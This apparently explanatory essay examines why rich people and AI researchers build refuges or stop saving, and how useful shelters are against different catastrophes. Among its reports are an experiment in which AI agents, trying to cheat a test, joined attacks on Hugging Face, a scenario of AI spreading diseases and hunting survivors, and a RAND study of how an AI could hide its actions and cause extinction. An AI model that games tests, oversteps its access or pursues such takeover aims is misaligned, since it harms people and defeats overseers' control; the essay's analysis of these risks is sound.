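Hoffman knew many of these people, so his guess is some evidence, but he had not surveyed them. He also compared the decision to buying a holiday home. Nearly every billionaire owns more than one house, and a ranch in Wyoming could count as a hideaway if its owner sometimes thought of it as a refuge in a crisis. SFist (2017) repeated the comparison in its summary of the article, calling apocalypse compounds "the new vacation homes".

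News coverage began to change the meaning of the estimate almost immediately. In 2017, Fox News stayed close to what Hoffman had said, but Business Insider gave an underground bunker as its example of the insurance, so its readers could easily conclude that half of Silicon Valley's billionaires owned bunkers. Eight years later, journalists and bloggers were still repeating the figure, often without saying that it was an old guess.

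Hoffman's estimate is also weak evidence that technology leaders fear AI. If half of the billionaires who don't fear an AI catastrophe have a hideaway, the likelihood ratio for owning one is at most 2, even if every billionaire who does fear a catastrophe has one.

Silicon Valley is an imperfect comparison group because some of its billionaires already had a stake in AI in 2017. Hoffman, for example, was one of OpenAI's first donors. The hedge-fund managers who were buying the same kinds of things are more useful, since most of them had no special knowledge of AI. Nobody seems to have estimated what share of hedge-fund managers made these purchases.

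### Spending a small part of a fortune

Yishan Wong, who ran Reddit before Huffman, told Osnos that technical people tend to think about risk mathematically. He said the preppers he knew considered a collapse unlikely, but the damage would be so severe that it was logical for people that rich to spend a fraction of their wealth on protection.

The same reasoning leads people to insure their houses, and it applies even more strongly to a billionaire considering a refuge, because spending the money doesn't change how they live. Richer buyers can justify the purchase with a smaller risk, so a billionaire who buys a refuge may think a disaster very unlikely. Kan's friend reasoned this way when he talked about the "expected value" of an escape hatch, which is the benefit of having one multiplied by the chance of needing it.

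Another technology executive told Osnos that the food in grocery stores depends on a supply chain that relies on GPS. GPS depends partly on the internet, which depends on DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. He thought it was rational to talk about how fragile these systems were, but said he was not claiming the end of the world was near.

A weak point in the argument is that a refuge is worth buying only if it would work. Gross asked how the owners would fly to Kansas if GPS had failed. Osnos replied that most of them expected social stability to decline gradually, giving them time to leave once they no longer felt safe in the city. A distant silo would be much less useful to someone who expected a sudden disaster.

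Levchin objected to wealthy prepping on moral grounds and called it one of the things that bothered him most about life in Silicon Valley. When people told him their plans for the apocalypse, he asked how much they had given to their local homeless shelter and what they had done about the social tensions that made them anxious. The economy was doing fairly well at the time, and he thought they should use their money to strengthen the country's institutions and help people in need. The think tank Institute for Policy Studies argued similarly in *To Billionaire Doomsday Preppers* that the rich should bring their wealth home and invest in their communities.

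A prepper could reply that a donation would barely change the chance of a collapse, whereas a refuge might save their family. That is reasonable for someone who stores some canned food, but less convincing from a billionaire, who can afford both and whose donations could make a noticeable difference to a city. It also doesn't work for people who fear an uprising against the rich, because some of the anger they are preparing for is directed at them, and fleeing to an island would not reduce it.

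Stewart Brand, who created the *Whole Earth Catalog*, an influential guide to tools and self-sufficient living, tried survivalism in the 1970s and decided it was strange to go around believing the world was about to end. By 2017 he was more impressed by how well societies recover, citing Japan's recovery from its tsunami and nuclear meltdowns. He expected society to carry on and face the harder, duller problem of looking after people who need help.

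### Five men and "the event"

Douglas Rushkoff, an American writer on technology and culture, wrote a 2018 essay about an invitation to speak at a luxury resort, and later expanded it into the book *Survival of the Richest*. The organiser offered him about half his annual salary as a professor. Rushkoff expected an audience of investment bankers, but instead five very rich men from the hedge fund world sat down around a table with him and asked questions.

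The men first asked about investments and technology, but soon wanted to know whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from climate change. One of them had nearly finished building an underground bunker system, and asked how he could keep control of his guards "after the event". He realised that his money might be worthless by then, leaving the guards no reason to obey him. The men considered putting locks on the food supply that only they could open, making the guards wear disciplinary collars, or replacing them with robots.

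Rushkoff explains that the men used "the event" to mean an environmental collapse, social unrest, a nuclear explosion, an unstoppable virus or a computer hack that brings everything down. A hostile AI isn't on the list. The men did talk about robots, but as a possible solution to their staffing problem.

Rushkoff is the only source for this story, and he doesn't name the men. He tells it to criticise a habit of using money and technology to escape from other people, so he had reason to pick the most shocking details. But the fears he reports are much like the ones Osnos heard from people who spoke under their own names.

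### American households

Storing supplies is normal in the United States. The *2023 National Household Survey on Disaster Preparedness* (2024), by the federal disaster agency FEMA, collected 7,604 responses. It found that 51% of adults said they were prepared for a disaster, and 48% had assembled or updated emergency supplies in the previous year. FEMA also asked about eleven other steps, such as making a plan or learning evacuation routes, and 57% had taken at least three of the twelve.

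These figures vary a lot from year to year. The share who had taken three or more steps rose from 46% in 2017 to 68% in 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, then fell to 55% by 2022. The share who had worked on their supplies rose from 33% to 48% between 2022 and 2023. The figures are also self-reported, and some people may count a torch and a few bottles of water as being prepared.

What people prepare for depends partly on where they live. In areas at high risk of hurricanes, 53% of people had assembled or updated supplies for one, and in areas at high risk of earthquakes, 39% had. Only 16% of those at higher risk of a radiological emergency had done so, so Altman's potassium iodide is more unusual than his batteries and water.

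In FEMA's survey, about 77% of adults thought a disaster was likely to affect them, and 91% of those adults had taken at least one of the twelve steps. Among the other 23%, 73% had taken a step. The likelihood ratio is 91 divided by 73, or about 1.25, so learning that a neighbour has taken a step should raise the estimated chance that they expect a disaster only from 77% to about 81%.

Taking one step to prepare is easy, since signing up for weather alerts counts, and having a concrete bunker would probably separate the two groups better. But FEMA was asking about disasters in general, and the same behaviour would be even weaker evidence that someone fears one particular disaster.

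Few people with supplies could last more than two weeks without water or power, according to the Pediatric Pandemic Network's *2024 National Preparedness Report*, which summarises FEMA's survey for the following year. TruePrepper, a commercial website for preppers, reports in *Prepping Statistics and Demographics* that 69% of people in the same survey had supplies, and that 18% of those said they could last more than a month. That is about one in eight of everyone surveyed.

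Chris Ellis, a US Army colonel who studies preparedness, made a lower estimate for 2020. Tuccille (2024), in *With Another Nasty Election Looming, Prepping Goes Mainstream*, reports his finding that 14.9 million Americans could have lasted at least 31 days at home that year without power, water or transport. About 6.7 million could have lasted 97 days or more, up from four million in 2017. In data from 2018, Ellis found that income, education and political party made little or no difference to whether someone was in the 31-day group. Rich people can buy a more impressive refuge, but willingness to prepare for a long disruption seems to be spread fairly evenly.

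Newer figures may be hard to find. Bloomberg's *Trump’s FEMA Abandons Programs to Prepare Americans for Disaster* (2026) reports that FEMA closed its household preparedness division in September 2025 to cut costs. That division analysed the survey, according to a notice FEMA had issued a few months earlier.

The public and the wealthy preppers differ more in how much they trust the government. Osnos told Gross that several survivalists had lost faith in it after its poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and some joked that FEMA stood for "foolishly expecting meaningful aid". In FEMA's 2024 survey, 53% of people expected help from some level of government after a disaster, and 72% were counting on family and friends, according to American Rifleman's *FEMA Notes Decline In Disaster Preparedness* (2025).

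### Countries where shelters are ordinary

Having access to a bunker in Switzerland is not evidence of a person's beliefs, because the country has aimed by law since the 1960s to provide a protected place for every resident. Builders of new homes have had to include a shelter or pay towards a public one. Switzerland now has about nine million places in roughly 370,000 shelters, enough for its entire population. Many of the shelters are in the basements of ordinary blocks of flats, where residents use them to store things like wine and skis.

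Finland has shelter places for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people, and Sweden has places for about seven million, roughly two-thirds of its population. All three countries began building these shelters because of war, long before modern AI.

The United States left shelter mostly to private households. According to a Grinnell College student guide to preppers, the American government did not build public nuclear bunkers for its citizens during the Cold War, and companies made money by selling them survival supplies. A rich American who wants the protection that Swiss tenants get with their rent has to build it privately, which looks eccentric.

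### What researchers have learned from preppers

For *Preparing for the unknown… unknowns*, Mills (2019) spent time with 39 preppers in 18 American states. The University of Kent's *US ‘prepping’ culture influenced by media and government fears* summarises his findings. Most of the preppers thought they couldn't rule out a disaster of some sort, but did not believe that an apocalyptic event was imminent. They followed the news closely, and the coverage of risks and disasters reinforced their sense that preparing was worthwhile.

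Altman expressed almost the same attitude in his email to Business Insider, which mentioned a tiny risk worth planning for. Thirty-nine people are too few to give reliable percentages, and preppers who agree to a researcher's visit may be more moderate than the rest. But Mills's work makes it much harder to argue that a person with a stockpile must expect to use it.

For *How to survive the end of the future*, Barker (2019) interviewed 18 preppers in the United Kingdom and attended more than a dozen of their gatherings. The crises the preppers had in mind ranged from short personal disruptions to the lasting collapse of society. In all of them, people lost access to basic services and the state didn't do enough to help. One organiser knew some preppers who felt ready with three tins of baked beans and a rucksack, and others with almost £15,000 worth of equipment who could look after themselves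 for more than two years.

Most people who prepare for emergencies seem to have local disasters in mind. *Attitudes, Motivators, and Barriers to Emergency Preparedness Using the 2016 Styles Survey* (Kruger, Chen and colleagues, 2018) found that about 40% of American adults felt prepared for emergencies, and that awareness of local disasters was the main motivator among those who did. AI occasionally appears in this research. *We spoke to survivalists prepping for disaster* (Sinclair, Campbell and Browne, 2019) lists potentially hostile machine intelligence among the sources of modern anxiety, alongside climate change and a global financial collapse.

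There is little evidence that anxious people prepare more. *Doomsday Prepping During the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites earlier work linking stronger prepping beliefs to bad daily experiences, but says the evidence linking prepping to anxiety was only anecdotal when the study began. This is another reason not to give Altman's health worries too much weight.

Preparing may also make people more afraid. The University of Liverpool's *The dark side of preparing for disaster*, which draws on research with mothers who stockpiled for Brexit, argues that pushing households to be self-sufficient makes them more anxious about their families' safety. A shelter owner who sounds frightened today may have been much calmer before building the shelter.

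## Land and shelters sought by AI researchers and their funders

Few of the wealthy preppers Osnos met had AI in mind. People who work on AI safety, and some who helped fund AI companies, have more directly named AI as a reason to prepare. A refuge can show which disaster they picture and whether they expect anyone to survive it. It adds little evidence about whether they fear AI, because most of them already say publicly that they do.

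### Talk of remote land at Anthropic

In September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that early employees of Anthropic had considered buying remote land in case AI went wrong. Outlets in several countries repeated the story but disagree about when the employees considered it.

Vesti.az, an Azerbaijani news site, reports in *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026) that employees seriously discussed plots of land in remote parts of the United States in Anthropic's early days, but did not complete a purchase. Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, reports in *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026) that some early employees are considering the idea now, so that they could leave quickly. The Korea Daily also uses the present tense, reporting that employees are scouting for properties.

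The word "early" may explain the disagreement. A sentence about early employees discussing land could mean that people who joined the company early are discussing it now, or that employees discussed it soon after the company was founded. Two of the three versions describe the interest as current, but that may only be a guess at what the same ambiguous phrase means.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and most of their early recruits came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. If those recruits talked about land for a refuge in 2021 or 2022, they probably feared an AI catastrophe before they joined, rather than because of something they saw at work, since the models of that time were far weaker than today's.

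A search that began in 2026 could be a response to new evidence. The Korea Daily describes an OpenAI security experiment in which around 700 AI agents, trying to cheat on a test, took part in attacks on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Coxon told the *Journal* that the findings had deeply shocked him and his colleagues, and someone who reacted like that might well start looking for a refuge.

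Some retellings also made the plans sound more advanced. Huxiu's article claims that the people speeding up AI are secretly pouring concrete for bunkers in the wilderness, but it reports only that some employees at Anthropic are thinking about land. DoNews' *Anthropic员工秘密筹划AI失控避难预案* (2026) says that Anthropic employees are using a private Slack channel to plan hidden refuges, and that their creed is that things will never be calm again. The creed seems to be a garbled version of a laptop sticker, which the Korea Daily quotes as "There is no going back to normal".

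DoNews also includes a response from Anthropic that the other retellings lack. The company supposedly said that its more than 3,500 employees hold a variety of views and that such discussions are a normal part of thinking about the ethics of technology. According to a disclaimer under the article, an AI model generated the text, so the response, though plausible, may be as garbled as the sticker.

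None of these accounts documents a purchase. Anthropic's early employees could easily have afforded one, since the company's market value reached about $1.76 trillion on its first day of trading in November. If the conversations began years ago and nobody has bought anything, buying can't have felt very urgent. But a buyer could have kept the purchase private.

Anthropic's early staff had different reasons for working there. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalls joining in late 2022, when about forty people worked in the office. At lunch someone said they were all there because they worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and an awkward pause followed.

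Vendrov also remembers an FBI agent telling the staff that several foreign intelligence agencies were probably already targeting them. An employee who wanted somewhere remote could therefore have been thinking of hostile states, as Sutskever was when he proposed his bunker. But fear of AI itself is the better explanation, because Vesti.az describes the danger as a collapse of civilisation caused by AI, and Huxiu describes it as AI going wrong.

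The land adds little evidence of that fear beyond what the company has published. Nolan notes that the company warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The conversations do suggest that some employees imagined a disaster that people could survive by being far from a city.

### Henry's tent

A young AI researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has begun preparing for an AI catastrophe. Rob Price interviewed him for a 2025 *Business Insider* article, which Huxiu reprinted in Chinese as *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026). The researcher, whom Price calls Henry, asked for a pseudonym because people look down on preppers and would do so even more if the disaster never came.

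Henry works at a small AI safety laboratory. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that within a few years AI will become powerful enough to threaten everyone's survival. That is slightly different from a 50% chance that everyone dies, since people might survive the threat, and his job is to help make sure they do.

In his spare time he was preparing a biodefence shelter, a sealed space with filtered air meant to keep out airborne disease. His design starts with a ready-made tent for growing plants indoors. He would stack several professional-grade filters in front of the air intake and stock the tent with water, supplies and long-lasting food. He expected to spend less than $10,000, including three years of food.

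Price's article gives the cost as an estimate for a tent Henry had not yet finished. The summary Huxiu places above the translation says he spent the money and built the tent, and later decided instead to buy land in California for a more permanent structure.

### How filtered air keeps out a disease

A fan pushes outside air through the filters and into the tent faster than it can easily escape, which keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside (positive pressure). Air therefore leaks outwards through every seam and zip, so almost all of the air that enters has passed through the filters. Germs outside would have to travel against that flow to get in through a hole.

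Hospitals use the same method to protect patients with weak immune systems. For patients with dangerous infections they do the reverse, keeping the room at a lower pressure than the corridor so that air leaks in and the germs stay inside.

Henry chose HEPA filters, which are dense mats of very fine fibres. The American standard requires them to stop at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, roughly the size that gets through most easily. Larger particles run into the fibres, while air molecules knock smaller ones around until they touch a fibre. Many viruses are only about 0.1 micrometres across, but they usually travel in larger droplets from someone's breath, and the filter also catches single viruses well.

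Stacking filters multiplies their effect. If each one lets through a fraction $p$ of the particles, then $n$ of them in a row let through

$$P = p^{\,n}$$

With $p = 0.0003$, one filter passes 3 particles in 10,000, and two in series pass about 9 in 100 million. A homemade shelter is unlikely to do that well, because air can leak around the edge of a badly fitted filter.

The people inside need a constant supply of fresh air. Two adults resting in a sealed tent of 18 cubic metres would raise the carbon dioxide level by about 0.2 percentage points an hour and would probably have headaches within a day. The fan must therefore keep running, and if the power fails, the tent loses both its pressure and its supply of fresh air.

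One person drinking three litres a day would also need more than three tonnes of water over three years, far more than a tent could comfortably hold. The occupants would have to bring water in safely from outside, which may be one reason Henry turned to a permanent site.

### Why Henry fears a pathogen

Henry told Price that he wanted protection from a deadly pathogen created by advanced AI or with its help. Someone without years of training might make one by using AI as an expert adviser. An AI system that people no longer controlled might also design one and get someone to produce it.

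A germ would suit a human attacker or a hostile AI because it copies itself. An attacker who released a small amount in a few airports could reach millions of people, whereas a bomb destroys only what is near it. A hostile AI would have another reason to choose disease, since a virus kills people without damaging the computers and power stations the AI would need.

A pathogen is also one of the few AI disasters that a tent could help people survive. The Korea Daily quotes Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, as saying that AI is "powerful enough to cause a billion deaths" in the hands of malicious people. If a pathogen killed that many, about one person in eight, a household that could breathe clean air for the worst months would have much better odds of surviving than its neighbours.

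Henry's shelter is the clearest case so far of someone preparing because of AI itself. He gave AI as the reason, estimated the risk, and chose equipment suited to the disaster he described. The same tent would work against a natural pandemic, so without the interview, no one could tell from the tent which disaster he had in mind.

### A shelter for $39,000

The Stockholm entrepreneur Ulrik Horn sells ready-made biodefence shelters. His company, Fonix, charges $39,000 for one and has taken pre-orders, according to Huxiu. That is about four times what Henry expected to pay for a tent and three years of food, but much less than the price of a private bunker with an armoured door.

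Horn worked in renewable energy after graduating in 2008, and turned to biosecurity more recently. He worries especially about mirror life, and fears that AI could speed up the research that leads to it. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

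Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* against making one, because immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules and might fail to detect a mirror version. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either, so it could spread through soil and water as well as people.

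Filters should stop mirror bacteria easily, since bacteria are usually larger than viruses. Outlasting them would be harder. An epidemic eventually runs short of people to infect, but a bacterium that lives in the soil could still be there after three years, when Henry's food ran out.

Horn's business shows that some people will put down money for this kind of protection. It is weaker evidence that they fear AI, because they may be worried about natural pandemics or biological weapons, and Horn has a product to sell. Biosecurity researchers and Altman's friends worried about engineered diseases long before chatbots could discuss them.

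### The FTX Foundation and Nauru

One plan, linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, involved a whole country. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, put $500 million into Anthropic. He and many of Anthropic's early staff were drawn to effective altruism, which tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and he was later convicted of fraud.

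In July 2023, FTX's new managers sued Bankman-Fried and other former executives to recover money for its customers. Their complaint quotes a memo between Bankman-Fried's brother, Gabriel, and an officer of the FTX Foundation, the company's charitable arm. The memo describes a plan to buy Nauru, a Pacific island state, and build a "bunker / shelter" there to ensure that most effective altruists would survive an event that killed 50% to 99.99% of people.

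The memo also proposed a laboratory and sensible rules on human genetic enhancement, and added that there were probably "other things it's useful to do with a sovereign country". The Korea Daily reports that the foundation never carried out the plan.

Nauru has about 12,000 inhabitants on 21 square kilometres, and it isn't clear how anyone could have bought it from them. The island has some merits as a refuge from disease. It is very remote, and it kept Covid from spreading among its people until 2022. It would be a much worse refuge in a long collapse of world trade, because mining has ruined most of the interior and the inhabitants import nearly all their food.

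The memo's range covers very different disasters, all short of human extinction. In a world of 8 billion people, a 50% death toll would leave 4 billion alive, and a 99.99% death toll would leave 800,000, about the population of a large city.

The quoted passages don't mention AI, and an engineered pandemic fits them better. Gabriel Bankman-Fried ran Guarding Against Pandemics, which lobbied for spending on prevention. An AI system able and willing to kill 99.99% of people would probably not spare the last 800,000, whereas a disease could easily miss a remote island. The memo must also predate FTX's collapse, which happened a few weeks before ChatGPT was released.

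Effective altruists have a philosophical reason to care about such a shelter. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war killing 99% of people would be much less bad than one killing everyone. Survivors could rebuild and might have descendants for millions of years, and extinction would prevent all of those lives. On this view, a refuge that kept a few thousand people alive could do enormous good, so a charity might fund one even if it thought the chance of needing it was very small.

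That argument calls for a mixed group of survivors with the skills to restart farming, medicine and industry. It doesn't explain why most of the survivors should be effective altruists. The authors may have thought that people who shared their values would rebuild a better world, or they may simply have wanted to save themselves and their friends.

The plaintiffs wanted to win their lawsuit, so they had every reason to quote the most embarrassing lines in their complaint. A memo also takes little effort to write, and rich organisations produce many bad ideas that nobody acts on. The memo is fair evidence that two people connected to a major funder of AI took the possibility of mass death seriously, but not that Sam Bankman-Fried had agreed to the plan or thought such an event likely.

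### People who stopped saving for retirement

Other people with similar fears have changed how they use their money instead of building shelters. Daniel Kokotajlo stopped saving for retirement in 2020, when he was 28. He joined OpenAI as a researcher two years later and resigned in 2024 because he was unhappy with how it handled safety. He told Price that he has a lot of money, mostly from equity, and plans to have less every year. He said he knew many other AI researchers who were doing the same.

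He stopped saving before he joined OpenAI, so his fear can't have come from anything he learned there. It seems to have grown since. In 2024 he told the *New York Times* that there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, has also stopped saving for retirement. He said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he expects AGI soon and finds it hard to imagine leaving his money untouched until he is 60 when the world will have changed so much. That reason would make just as much sense if he expected AI to make everyone rich, though he may well fear a disaster.

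A rough calculation shows why this second possibility matters. Suppose that savings grow by a factor of $1 + r$ each year after inflation, and that $q$ is the chance that the owner will be alive after $T$ years, in a world where the money is still useful. A dollar saved today is then worth, on average,

$$E = q\,(1+r)^{T}$$

A dollar saved at 28 and growing 5% a year becomes about $4.76 at 60. If there is a 50% chance that the money will be useless by then, it is worth $2.38 on average, and at a 70% chance it is worth $1.43. The average falls below the original dollar only when that chance passes 79%.

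How much people save depends on more than the average outcome they expect. A dollar may bring more pleasure at 30 than at 60, and someone with valuable equity already has wealth to fall back on. But a large risk of extinction would normally lead a careful person to save less, but not to stop. Those who stop probably also think that money will matter much less if AI goes well, because machines will have made most things cheap.

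AI researchers also sacrifice less than most people when they stop saving for retirement. A well-paid researcher who turned out to be wrong could start again at 40 and still retire comfortably. About a quarter of American adults who haven't retired have no retirement savings, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, so an observer can infer very little from an empty pension account unless its owner explains it.

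Some of the people Price interviewed responded to AI by trying to make more money. Haroon Choudery, who runs an AI startup, sees the next few years as his last chance to build wealth for his children, because he expects moving up in society to become much harder afterwards. A cryptocurrency writer known as Redphone warned that families who miss the chance could end up as something like peasants, ruled by the owners of AI. Both expect money to matter more after AI takes over intellectual work, and a shelter would do little to help with that.

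David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has increased his savings because the future of AI is uncertain, though he isn't very worried. He thinks many clever people in the Bay Area live and work together, follow the same forums and podcasts, and find it hard to step back from an extreme view of AI once immersed in it. If he is right, the number of researchers who have given up on their pensions is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them got the idea from one another.

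### Why the two responses imply different futures

A shelter and a pension pay off in different worlds. The table gives a rough idea of when each would be worth having.

| What happens | Is a shelter useful? | Are retirement savings useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Life goes on much as before | No | Yes |
| AI takes many jobs, but society holds together | Rarely | Yes, perhaps more than usual |
| AI makes almost everything cheap | No | Not very |
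| A catastrophe leaves survivors | Yes | Probably not, if banks and currencies fail |
| Everyone dies | No | No |

Henry's tent makes sense only if he gives some weight to the fourth row, in which AI kills a very large number of people but a family with clean air and enough food survives into a world worth living in.

Someone who stops saving and builds nothing probably has in mind the third row or the last, where savings or a shelter would be of little use. Kokotajlo described both outcomes in *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years that he published with four co-authors in 2025. In one ending, people keep control of AI and grow very rich. In the other, AI systems spread diseases through the world's cities, trigger them with a chemical spray, and send drones to kill the few survivors, including preppers in bunkers.

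The two responses can also go together. A person who expects a catastrophe with survivors has reason to spend pension savings on tinned food, which would keep its value when a bank account might not. Building a shelter therefore doesn't show that someone is more hopeful about AI overall. Henry's 50% and Kokotajlo's 70% are estimates of slightly different things, but both are very high, and the two men seem to disagree mainly about whether there would be anywhere to hide.

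Henry apparently puts much more money into preventing the disaster than into surviving it. He gives a third of his income to nonprofits that work on AI safety. If he earned $150,000 a year, for example, that would be $50,000, enough to buy five of his tents. He has also sworn off dating so that he can concentrate on his research.

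## Which catastrophes a shelter could protect against

Different refuges suit different disasters. Henry's tent suits one in which most people die but anyone with clean air and stored food can live. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) describes building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people in the refuge will survive it, and that they can then help civilisation recover when people outside could not.

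Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought a refuge would make little difference in most of the disasters he considered. He called earthquakes and hurricanes "underkill", because they leave enough survivors for civilisation to recover without a refuge. Runaway AI was "overkill", since something that powerful could easily destroy the refuge too. Climate change lasts too long to wait out. Turchin and Green's *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* draws the same conclusion from earlier research, that most catastrophes are too small or too large for a bunker to matter.

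A private shelter has to do less than a refuge meant to help humanity recover, because it only has to keep one family alive. Hurricanes are far too small to count among the global catastrophes Beckstead considers, but they are one of the best reasons to have a strong room on Kauai. Neither kind of refuge would help in a catastrophe severe enough to kill the people inside.

The table gives rough judgements for someone who has already reached the refuge.

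| Threat | Supplies at home | Remote house | Hardened shelter | What would defeat them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Useful for weeks, away from the blasts | Avoids most blasts | Good against fallout, until the food runs out | Short warning, years of poor harvests |
| Natural pandemic | Useful for weeks or months | Useful for months | Adds little | Visitors, staff, a need for hospital care |
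| Engineered pandemic | Useful for weeks or months | Useful for months, perhaps longer | Adds a lot if it filters the air | Infection before anyone notices the disease |
| Civil unrest | Useful for days or weeks | Good if nobody comes | Good against a short attack | Disloyal guards, a siege |
| Loss of power or food supply | Useful for weeks or months | Good with a well and farmland | Adds little | Lack of fuel, medicine and spare parts |
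| Seizure by a state | No use | Useful briefly, if secret | Delays arrest | Police or soldiers who can wait |
| AI disaster with survivors | As for the war, disease or blackout it causes | The same | The same | Several disasters at once |
| Takeover by a far more capable AI | No use | Perhaps a delay | Perhaps a delay | The AI's later use of the land |

### Nuclear war

A shelter protects people from fallout better than from anything else in a nuclear war. Fallout is radioactive dust, and most of its radiation fades quickly. A standard approximation for the dose rate $t$ hours after an explosion is

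$$R(t) = R_1\,t^{-1.2}$$

where $R_1$ is the rate after one hour. After two days the rate has fallen to about 1% of $R_1$, and after two weeks to about 0.1%. A family with a good basement and two weeks of food and water could therefore survive fallout that would kill them outdoors.

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which is too little time to fly from San Francisco to Kauai. Beckstead doubted that officials would have time to get inside the government's own bunkers. A shelter owner would have to leave home at the start of a crisis, and probably return several times after false alarms.

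A large nuclear war could also ruin harvests. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out. According to *Public health and nuclear winter*, it would stay there for several years, blocking sunlight and cooling the ground. Beckstead found that shelters generally hold no more than about a year's food. Switzerland's had enough for four and a half months, though one American firm advertised shelters that could support people for up to five years. Most owners would therefore outlast the fallout but have to come out during a famine.

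Heat from people and machines also becomes a problem during a longer stay. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (2020) warns that an underground refuge would overheat unless it could send that heat to the surface or into rock, groundwater or ice.

In a nuclear winter, a shelter's location probably matters more than its construction. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 documents on how well different places would withstand global catastrophes. Australia and New Zealand do well because the southern hemisphere has no nuclear-armed states and its oceans would moderate the cooling. The United States does badly, since frost could damage most drinking-water systems north of 25 degrees latitude, an area that includes almost all of the American mainland. Kauai is a little south of that line, but Pearl Harbor,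 an obvious target, is on the next large island.

No country did well against every threat. New Zealand has active volcanoes and is in one of the zones where solar storms are most likely to damage power grids. Australia did best overall, but it would still need to trade with other countries.

### Natural and engineered pandemics

Distance from other people protects well against disease, because most infections spread through contact or shared air. A household with enough food can stay at home, and a remote house makes it easier to avoid people. Thick walls add no protection, although filtered air would help against a germ that travels far on the wind.

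A family would have to hide until there is a vaccine or the epidemic ends. Regulators authorised the first Covid vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, so a year's food would almost have lasted until the family could get vaccinated. A much deadlier virus could keep laboratory and factory staff at home and delay a vaccine for years.

The Covid pandemic was a large test of isolation. Jehn and colleagues report 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people in island states and 194.3 elsewhere. In 2020 and 2021, places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had about two fewer deaths per 100,000 than normal, while other places had 166.5 more. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not on the mainland, which suggests that being surrounded by sea helped. But a closed border also keeps out foreigners who own houses on the island,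 as New Zealand's did.

In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) scored 20 island states as places where humanity might survive. They were considering whole societies with farms, hospitals and a government. A rich family alone in a remote house would have none of these, so even if they avoided the virus, they could die of a treatable condition such as appendicitis.

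An engineered virus with a long incubation period would be harder to avoid, because the owner might carry it into the refuge before anyone knew it existed. It would still have trouble reaching everybody. Beckstead pointed to more than 100 peoples who have little contact with outsiders, and to submarine crews, who can stay underwater for over 90 days. He thought a refuge's occupants could be the sole survivors of a pandemic only if somebody had designed it to kill everyone, and he doubted they would be even then.

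### Unrest, blackouts and hunger

A remote house offers good protection from a riot, because riots usually stay in cities. If disorder lasted and spread, the owner might need guards, and the rich men Rushkoff met had no good way to keep guards loyal once money was worthless. Guards would also want to bring their families. A five-year food supply for a family of four would last less than six months if it also had to feed ten guards' families of the same size.

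Many people would survive a long power failure at first. Jehn and colleagues write that cities would quickly become death traps after a catastrophe because they need constant deliveries, which is a good reason to have a house elsewhere. But they add that isolated islands can soon run short of fuel and medicine. A generator that burns one litre of diesel an hour uses almost 9,000 litres in a year. Solar panels need no fuel, but they would produce much less power in a nuclear winter.

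How long a blackout lasts may depend on how old the grid is. Ukraine was able to return to manual control after Russian cyberattacks disrupted its grid's digital systems. More modern grids are less likely to have that option, so the same attack might do more lasting damage in a richer country.

A bunker would hold only a tiny part of the food left after a collapse, because grain stores, livestock and fish would remain. Beckstead thought a refuge might help in a famine mainly because it was secret and isolated, so its occupants wouldn't have to share their food or fight over it. An armed gang that seized a grain store could do equally well.

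### Seizure by a state

A private refuge could not hold out for long against a determined state, and neither could the bunker Sutskever proposed. A remote house might hide someone for a few days, but officials could find it through land records. A scientist who feared being seized would do better to leave the country early. A second passport like Thiel's would be more useful for that than a bunker, though it wouldn't stop foreign agents.

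### AI disasters that leave survivors

An AI disaster short of a takeover would probably affect most people through a disease, a war or a blackout. For example, a person might use AI to design a virus, or an AI system might disable the power grid. Supplies that help in an ordinary epidemic, war or blackout would also help in one caused by AI.

AI could cause several disasters at once. Beckstead considered only single catastrophes, since independent ones rarely coincide, but an AI system's attacks would not be independent. The system could interrupt fuel deliveries while a disease was spreading, and a family prepared for either problem might not survive both.

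Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, tried to work out how an AI could kill every human. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, Vermeer reports that even launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A combination of pathogens could be close to 100% lethal, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Isolation was the main obstacle to extinction in that scenario, which suggests that a remote house could offer some protection.

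A refuge would not protect people from the other route to extinction that the team considered plausible. A few hundred megatons of certain greenhouse gases, far stronger than carbon dioxide, could make the whole planet too hot for people. The gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, so nobody could wait in a bunker for them to clear.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it had that objective, controlled the necessary physical systems, could hide its actions and persuade people to help it, and could keep operating without people. An AI that lacked one of these might still kill a billion people before it failed, and a shelter would be most valuable in that kind of disaster.

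### Hiding from a superintelligence

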